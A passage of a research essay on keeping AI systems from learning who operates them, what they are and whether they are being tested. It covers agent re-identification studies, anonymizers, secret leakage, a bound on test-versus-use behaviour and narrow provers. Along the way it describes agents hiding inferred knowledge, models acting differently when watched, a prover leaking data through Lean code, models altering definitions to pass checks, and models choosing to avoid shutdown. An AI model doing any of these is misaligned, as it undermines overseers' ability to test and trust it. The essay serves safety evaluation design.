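Masking changed under half a percent of the characters, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a number of years. False details worked best, and no model identified the person in 44 of the 143 interviews where they were used. They failed in the others partly because the replacement missed some passages. Several models also attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept the candidate that fitted everything else. An agent might treat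 a false company name as a typo if the rest of its surroundings pointed to the real company.

Telling the model not to identify anyone is simpler than any of these treatments. When Wen and Li did this, the average fell to 21.6%, lower than for any edited text. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, it had already appeared in the model's search results. An agent told not to work out who runs it may therefore still find out and leave the answer out of what it writes.

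### When a model does the cleaning

An operator with too much free text for people to edit could give the job to another language model. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built such a cleaner, called AURA. It works in several steps:

1. A model with web search lists the details in a text that could identify the speaker.
2. A model rewrites the text repeatedly, until another model can no longer infer those details or a limit on the number of rounds is reached.
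3. The program compares the rewritten text with the original to find the passages that changed, and blanks them out.
4. A model proposes several ways to fill the blanks. The program discards versions that are too specific, if it can, then picks the one that reveals least, and uses lost information to break ties.

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 real interviews that an agent had previously matched to a person or a small group. After ordinary name masking, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers. They identified between 0 and 7 after the interviews were processed by the versions of AURA that search each text for identifying details. These versions kept 72% to 76% of the information that a researcher might want. That loss may be acceptable in a study of people's opinions, but an agent may not be able to fix a fault if a quarter of the error message is missing.

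A cleaner that reads the original text has any secret in that text in its context, and this can affect what it writes. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put a random number in the context of eight models and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused when asked directly. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers of the same length, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the answers. It recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus.

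This probably happens because models avoid the number they were told to keep secret. If a model repeatedly lists two-digit numbers but never writes 47, the secret is probably 47. Firmer instructions can make this worse. The decoder got about 5% of Opus's digits right when the instruction was terse, which is no better than guessing, but 64% when it was a long and emphatic policy. Gemini leaked heavily whatever the wording.

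A cleaner might do the same with names. If it invents a new company name for every document but avoids the real one, Valdor, then Valdor will be missing from a long list of plausible names. This is a much weaker signal than a missing two-digit number, because there are far more possible names. Fairoze and colleagues also needed a decoder trained on many answers from the same model, found almost no leakage from open-ended requests, and did not test free-text secrets such as names. The operator can easily reduce the risk by using an ordinary program to remove the known names before the cleaner reads the text, and nobody needs to tell the cleaner which name it is protecting.

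### An agent that can ask questions

Fixed text gives every reader the same information, but an agent can choose each request based on the last answer, so it can look for whatever would best separate the remaining candidates.

The assistant can also use a filter to identify the operator. Suppose the harness replaces the operator's name, "Valdor", with "Tarnel" in everything the chemistry assistant reads. If the assistant saves a list of twenty chemical companies that includes Valdor and then reopens the file, only the operator's name will have changed. To prevent this, the harness would have to replace all company names or keep track of which text the assistant wrote.

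Even the rebuilt stock line is vulnerable to an agent that asks many questions. One answer about one chemical reveals very little, but the answers for 500 unusual chemicals would form a fingerprint of the company's research. Random noise protects only temporarily against repeated questions. If the harness adds a random delay to hide how fast a server is, an agent can reduce the effect of the noise to a tenth by averaging 100 requests. The noninterference requirement therefore has to hold for every sequence of requests an agent could make, including requests that no sensible chemist would send.

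The experimental evidence is less one-sided. When Fairoze and colleagues chose each new prompt based on the digits already recovered, the success rate for recovering four-digit secrets rose from 44% to 82% for Opus but fell from 44% to 23% for Gemini. In Wen and Li's study, web search helped every model that was tested both with and without it. With search, the best models identified 47% to 48% of all 822 people, while three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% from memory alone. The hard part was finding the right page, since the models identified the person in 91% of cases once the name appeared in the search results.

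The researchers had told all of these models or attackers what to look for. The chemistry assistant has no reason to probe its stock tool, but it might ask the same 500 questions in a year of ordinary synthesis planning. An operator can at least see an agent's requests and limit their number, but has no such control over a document the agent has already read.

### How much harm can a small leak do?

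If zero is out of reach, the operator needs to know how much a small leak matters. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, answers this for one of the four facts, whether the system is in a test or in use. Let R be that fact, and let a loss between 0 and B measure how bad each action is. The risk gap Δ is the difference between the system's average loss in tests and its average loss in use. Santos-Grueiro's bound is

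Δ ≤ B × √(2 × I(Z; R))

with the information measured in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The argument has three steps. Average losses can differ only as far as the system's actions differ between tests and use. The information that the actions carry about R limits this difference. And if the system learns about R only through its observations, its actions cannot carry more information about R than the observations do.

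Suppose the folder described earlier appears in 90% of tests and 30% of ordinary jobs, so that it leaks 0.30 bits. Under the bound, the risk gap can be at most 64% of the maximum loss. A system that did the worst possible thing whenever the folder was missing, and was harmless otherwise, would have a gap of 60%, so the bound is fairly tight here. Cleaning the inputs lowers the bound slowly because it depends on the square root of the leak. A leak of 0.01 bits still allows a gap of about 12%, and the operator would have to cut that leak a hundredfold to reduce the gap to 1.2%.

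The proof assumes that tests and ordinary use are equally likely, that the loss has a maximum, and that R affects the system's actions only through Z. A forgotten channel, such as timing, would break the last assumption. The proof also needs the same action to be equally bad in both settings, although Santos-Grueiro's definitions allow the loss to differ. For example, an agent that cannot tell the two settings apart might delete a database in the sandbox and a real one in use. No information about R leaks and the agent behaves identically, but the harm is far greater in use. The bound therefore limits how much a system can change its behaviour between the two settings. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a similar limit on behaviour without using a loss function.

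Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that I(Z; R) usually can't be calculated for long texts, and instead tries to train models not to detect such facts. While the model learns its task, a small classifier predicts the hidden fact from the activations in the model's last layer, and the training penalises the model whenever the prediction is right. Santos-Grueiro tested this on two small open-weight models, using simple cues to stand in for the difference between testing and use. In one experiment, the cue was whether the user was a scientist or a flat-earther, and the unwanted behaviour was telling flat-earthers that the Earth is flat.

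The results were erratic. With a Qwen model, the classifier could only guess once training pressure reached about half its maximum, but the model went on agreeing with flat-earthers until the pressure was near its maximum. The cue evidently still affected the model's answers in a way the classifier could not detect. With a Llama model, the fault disappeared at moderate pressure and came back at higher pressure. Santos-Grueiro concludes that such training makes the hidden fact harder for a model to use but does not erase it. Similarly, if an operator cleans tool outputs and a classifier or another language model then fails to guess the company, a better guesser might still succeed.

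## Can a narrow domain such as mathematics or protein design be cleaned well enough?

An operator who confines a system to one technical subject has much less to clean. A proof checker or a protein database returns only a few kinds of output, mostly with fixed fields, so an engineer can allow or refuse each field. Developers can also train a narrow system on text that hardly mentions AI, so it may not understand a clue that gets through. Hubinger's STEM AI relied on this kind of confinement.

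Mathematics is the most favourable case because whether a proof is correct does not depend on who runs the checker. The chemistry assistant's stock tool, by contrast, had to reveal something about its operator to be useful.

### An error from a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A prover, a system that searches for such proofs, usually fails many times before it succeeds. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's prover, AlphaProof Nexus, uses these failures. A language model edits a draft proof, Lean tries to compile the draft after each turn, and any error message guides the next edit.

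Suppose Valdor, the chemical company from the earlier examples, runs a prover. A failed attempt might produce this output, which is invented and slightly simplified:

```
[812/813] Building Valdor.Bound (4.1s)
/home/jmeier/.elan/toolchains/lean4---v4.29.0/bin/lean
error: Valdor/Bound.lean:12:2: unsolved goals
n : ℕ
h : 0 < n
⊢ 1 ≤ n ^ 2
```

The last three lines are the goal state, which lists what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. Here, n is a whole number greater than 0, and the prover has to show that n² is at least 1.

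| Part of the message | What it can reveal | Does the prover need it? |
|---|---|---|
| User and project names in the paths | The operator and an employee | No |
| Lean version | The earliest date on which this could be happening | Only if the version changes |
| Build time | The speed of the computer | No |
| Number of files built | The size of the project | No |
| Line and column | Nothing about identity | Yes |
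| Kind of error | Nothing about identity | Yes |
| Goal state | The subject of the problem | Yes |

The harness could reduce all this to `12:2 unsolved goals`, followed by the goal state. The version matters because theorem names change between releases, but a prover trained and run on a single version doesn't need the version number. Time limits are less of a problem because Lean normally stops a long computation after a set number of memory allocations, not seconds, so it stops at the same point on a slow computer as on a fast one.

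The same proof attempt would then produce the same reduced message at every company. That meets the noninterference standard for this channel, as long as the operator also deals with two gaps.

The first is the file the prover works on. The AlphaProof Nexus paper prints an example file that opens with a comment containing the web address of a collection of problems on Google DeepMind's GitHub page. The address is weak evidence about who runs the prover, since anyone can use the collection, though in this case it points to the right company. Deleting the address would not affect the proof, but deleting every comment might, because the collection also uses comments to state each problem in ordinary language, which could help a language model.

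The second gap is more serious. Lean is a full programming language, and a Lean file can run a program while Lean checks it. A prover that may write any Lean code could therefore read an environment variable and print its value in an error message. The harness has to restrict which commands the prover may use, or run Lean in a container that holds no identifying information. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the DeepMind collection, describes extra checks against a related problem, in which models change local definitions so that Lean accepts a proof of the wrong statement.

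### What narrowness costs

The best provers today are not narrow. *Formal Conjectures* compares several systems on 100 statements, none of them an open problem when the researchers chose the set:

| System | Share proved |
|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5, a small open-weight model, with Lean tools | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, one answer without tools | 38.6% |
| AlphaProof, a specialised prover with 3 billion parameters | 48.7% |
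| AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools | 68.0% |

The results with tools come from single runs, so small differences mean little, and the systems used different amounts of computing power. Still, AlphaProof alone proved over a quarter fewer statements than Claude with tools. The general model also seems to account for much of the combined system's success. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, a version with only a language model and Lean's feedback could solve all nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved, though at greater cost on the hardest ones.

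Gemini and Claude learned in training that they are AI models, and cleaning up error messages won't remove that knowledge. An operator who wants a prover without it would have to use a specialised model, which will probably solve fewer problems. Even a specialised model may have learned about AI if its developers also trained it on ordinary text.

### AI credits in mathematical libraries

Most provers also need a library of known results. The largest for Lean is Mathlib, which volunteers maintain. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* allows AI-written code but warns that, as of March 2026, such code falls far short of the library's standards. In the description of their proposed change, contributors who use AI must name the tool and explain how they used it.

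The part of that description above a dividing line becomes the commit message, and contributors can keep remarks out of the message by writing them below the line. A tool's name may therefore end up in Mathlib's history without appearing in the library's files. A prover needs the definitions and theorems but not the history, so the operator can withhold these credits without depriving the prover of anything it needs.

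The growing number of AI contributions may change where the credits appear. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, discusses a proposal to send AI-generated results to a separate library. An operator could then exclude most of this work by leaving out that library. But if the prover needed those results, it would learn from a description of the library that machines prove theorems.

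The DeepMind collection contains more obvious clues. Alongside its 7,559 statements is a file called `AGENTS.md` with guidance for AI tools, and contributors used such tools for most of their recent submissions. For 1,084 of the collection's 2,923 solved research problems, a label links to a proof kept elsewhere. The label gives the proof's language but not its discoverer, though the link's address may name an AI project. DeepMind, for example, publishes its prover's results in a repository called `alphaproof-nexus-results`. Anyone testing a prover would remove these links anyway, because they lead to the answers.

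Each statement also has a tag that shows whether the problem is open or solved. A prover that reads "solved" has some reason to suspect a test or a training exercise. Removing the tag is easy, though a prover may recognise a famous theorem from the statement alone. Open problems leave less to hide because a test is almost the same as real use, and a prover that finds a proof during a test has made a discovery. Of the 100 open problems the researchers set aside for testing, 17 have since moved to the solved category, three of them because somebody found that the literature had already settled them.

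Research papers are harder to clean than Lean files because they credit AI systems in free text, with no separate field to delete. The bibliography of *Formal Conjectures*, for example, credits a mathematician "using Claude Fable" with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. A prover that reads papers for ideas will encounter more of these credits as AI systems solve more problems.

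### Predicted names and structures of proteins

In protein databases, some of the AI credits also help users judge how far to trust the data. UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022) describes ProtNLM, a Google Research language model that predicts a protein's name from its amino acid sequence. UniProt, the leading public database of protein sequences, contained over 200 million sequences at the time, over 50 million of them "uncharacterised", according to EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*. MaizeGDB, a database for maize researchers, reports that ProtNLM named about 49 million of the uncharacterised sequences, or up to a quarter of the whole database.

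UniProt distinguishes experimental results from computer predictions. Suppose an assistant is looking for enzymes that break down a plastic, and a search returns forty proteins with promising names. If thirty of those names are predictions, the assistant should treat them more cautiously than the other ten. If an operator deleted the source of each name, the assistant could no longer tell which thirty those were.

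A neutral label such as "predicted, method 1" would still warn that an entry is a prediction, while hiding the model and its developer. The number shows which predictions came from the same model. Those predictions may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. The operator would also have to clean any links. For example, the address of the original file of ProtNLM's predictions contains both Google's name and the model's.

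UniProt also links to protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold model. If the harness deleted only the name "AlphaFold", the assistant could mistake the most reliable parts of a structure for the least reliable. In the standard file for an experimental structure, one column shows how uncertain or mobile each atom's position is, so a high number is a warning. AlphaFold's files use the same column for a confidence score, where a high number is good. The harness could prevent this mistake by converting both measures to a common scale and marking each structure as measured or predicted.

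Some predictions are easier to separate. Google's *Using Deep Learning to Annotate the Protein Universe* (2022) describes a model that added about 6.8 million entries to Pfam, a database of protein families. Google released these entries under a separate name, Pfam-N, so an operator can leave them out without editing any records. But the operator would then lose additions that Google estimated matched the previous decade's progress on the database.

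All of these credits are about other systems. An assistant that reads them can learn that AI models work on proteins, which makes it easier to infer that it might be an AI model itself, but it cannot learn its own name or operator from them. A model that takes a target shape and returns a sequence of amino acids would not see the credits. If it also received laboratory results, the harness could pass on the binding strength and yield and leave out the date, instrument and laboratory's name.

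### Keeping a subject out of the training data

Clean inputs do little for a model that already learned about AI in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning a whole subject, in this case biology that could be relevant to weapons.

The researchers used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for the final phase. A less strict version used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

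On one test of the missing knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also substantially resisted relearning the subject over 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word-sized pieces) of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on general encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

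Supplying the knowledge in the context was much easier. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the context included the abstract with the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this. But that safeguard also failed when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the abstracts.

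Filtering the training data therefore cannot replace cleaning the inputs. A filtered model with a search tool may learn what was filtered out once it finds the right page. The comparison with AI is imperfect because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer factual questions, not whether they applied the facts to themselves.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered out text about AI. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the main training text and 7.88% of the later text, including discussions of AI and stories about hostile machines, but it was designed to leave basic knowledge of AI in place. They then had models choose between two options in invented situations, where one option served the AI's own interests, for instance by avoiding a shutdown. An unfiltered model chose the self-interested option 45% of the time, and the filtered model chose it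 31% of the time. After further training, the filtered model's average score on general tests was only one percentage point lower.

The prompts told these models that they were AI assistants, so the experiment measured how a model expects an AI to behave, not whether it knows that it is one. The results also give a reason to doubt that keeping a model ignorant is the best policy. When the researchers left the ordinary text in and added documents about well-behaved AI systems, the model chose the bad option only 9% of the time. The models were small and the questions simple, but in this experiment, teaching a model about good AI systems worked better than removing text about bad ones.

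A different part of training seems to teach a model to speak as an AI. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced this in two families of small models by searching their training data and testing them at many points during training. Stock "as an AI" denials of consciousness were rare in the general text but common in the example conversations that developers later use to turn a model into an assistant. For one family, OLMo 2, these conversations contained about 0.6 billion tokens, 0.015% as many as the 4 trillion in the general text.

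Even after this training, the habit was shallow, and the models mostly went back to their earlier behaviour when Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. One model, asked to write its own diary, described an ordinary human day. The largest of these models had only 1.4 billion parameters, so bigger assistants may have a firmer sense of what they are.

The developer of a theorem prover could leave all conversations out of its training data, since a prover doesn't need to hold conversations. The prover would then probably not describe itself as an AI, but it could still work out that it is one if the rest of its training text explained what AI systems are.

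### Could a model without the concept read a clue?

If a model's training data never described AI systems, the model could still see `CLAUDECODE=1` in a log and learn which strings tend to appear near it. But nothing in its training would connect the name to a kind of machine, let alone to the model itself.

The closest experiments use models trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The researchers gave it several short computer programs as examples and asked it to write new ones. Its few correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. It could use code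 a little without having read about digital computers. A theorem-proving model could likewise make good use of an error message without recognizing that a program had sent it.

The same project shows how hard it is to keep a concept out. The researchers filtered for anachronisms, but an early version of the model still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains information about the United Nations. Such facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. A filter that misses the United Nations would probably miss some mentions of AI too. The researchers also used Claude to grade the model's answers during training, and an earlier version trained this way wrote in lists, like a modern website. An AI's preferences can therefore affect a model even if no training document describes an AI.

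A model that lacks a concept can probably still acquire it by reading. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), several historical models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930 need 19% to 42% more bits to encode text from after their cutoff than text from before it. The later text is therefore harder for them to predict, but far from unintelligible. Together with the finding that filtered models can use biology they have just read, this suggests that one clear article about AI might be enough to teach a model the concept. None of these experiments tested that directly.

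Without such an article, a model would have to form the concept from patterns in its inputs. A prover that receives only goal states could still learn that each reply depends on the attempt before it, and that certain kinds of attempt recur. It might predict the replies better if it represented whatever produces the attempts. That representation would be a rudimentary self-model, of the kind Byrnes expected any agent to develop, even though the prover had no word for AI.

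Mathematics could give the system more clues about what it is. Supporting files in the DeepMind collection define Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and the VC dimension, a measure from the theory of machine learning. Rubi and Johannes's worry about a system that knows machines can make predictions would apply here. But the system couldn't infer its developer's name from goal states if they would be the same whoever the developer was.

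### Four designs

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. Nobody appears to have built the first three designs and tested what they can learn about themselves. Both provers are rated on the assumption that the developer trained them from scratch on mathematics and left out text about AI.

| Design | That it is an AI | Which model it is | Who developed and operates it | Whether it is in training, testing or use |
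|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover with fixed-format replies | Plausibly withheld | Plausibly withheld | Plausibly withheld | Plausibly withheld, if all three use similar problems |
| Prover with a library | Doubtful | Plausibly withheld | Plausibly withheld, without the history, links and comments | Partly withheld |
| Scientific assistant with a literature snapshot | Not withheld | Partly withheld | Partly withheld | Partly withheld |
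| General agent with a shell or live search | Not withheld | Not reliably withheld | Not reliably withheld | Withheld only if the test resembles ordinary work |

The case is strongest for the fixed-format prover because an engineer can check every field it receives. The prover sees its own attempts, which may be as distinctive as any other model's output, but it has no list of models to compare them with. The first column is the least certain for this design, since the prover might form a rudimentary model of itself. It would still lack most of what people mean by knowing that one is an AI, such as knowing that companies build these systems and can replace them.

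Adding a library mainly weakens the first column. The operator can remove the library's credits, but must keep the theory of computation if the prover needs it. A library can also contain problems that the prover recognises as exercises. If the operator adds its own unpublished results, their subject may reveal what kind of company the operator is.

A scientific assistant has to read ordinary language, and recent papers on proteins or mathematics discuss AI openly, so the operator should assume that the assistant will work out that it is an AI. Using a snapshot of the data from before the model's release may keep the model's name hidden if its developer never taught it that name, but very few commercial models meet that condition. The operator can remove its own name from the data, but a year of questions about one narrow group of enzymes might still identify a small company.

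AISI tried to hide its own name from a general agent and failed, but it had told the agent to look. This is the closest thing to a direct test for general agents. Live search is no easier to clean. The fourth fact is the exception, but hiding it means leaving realistic names, files and errors in place rather than cleaning them out.
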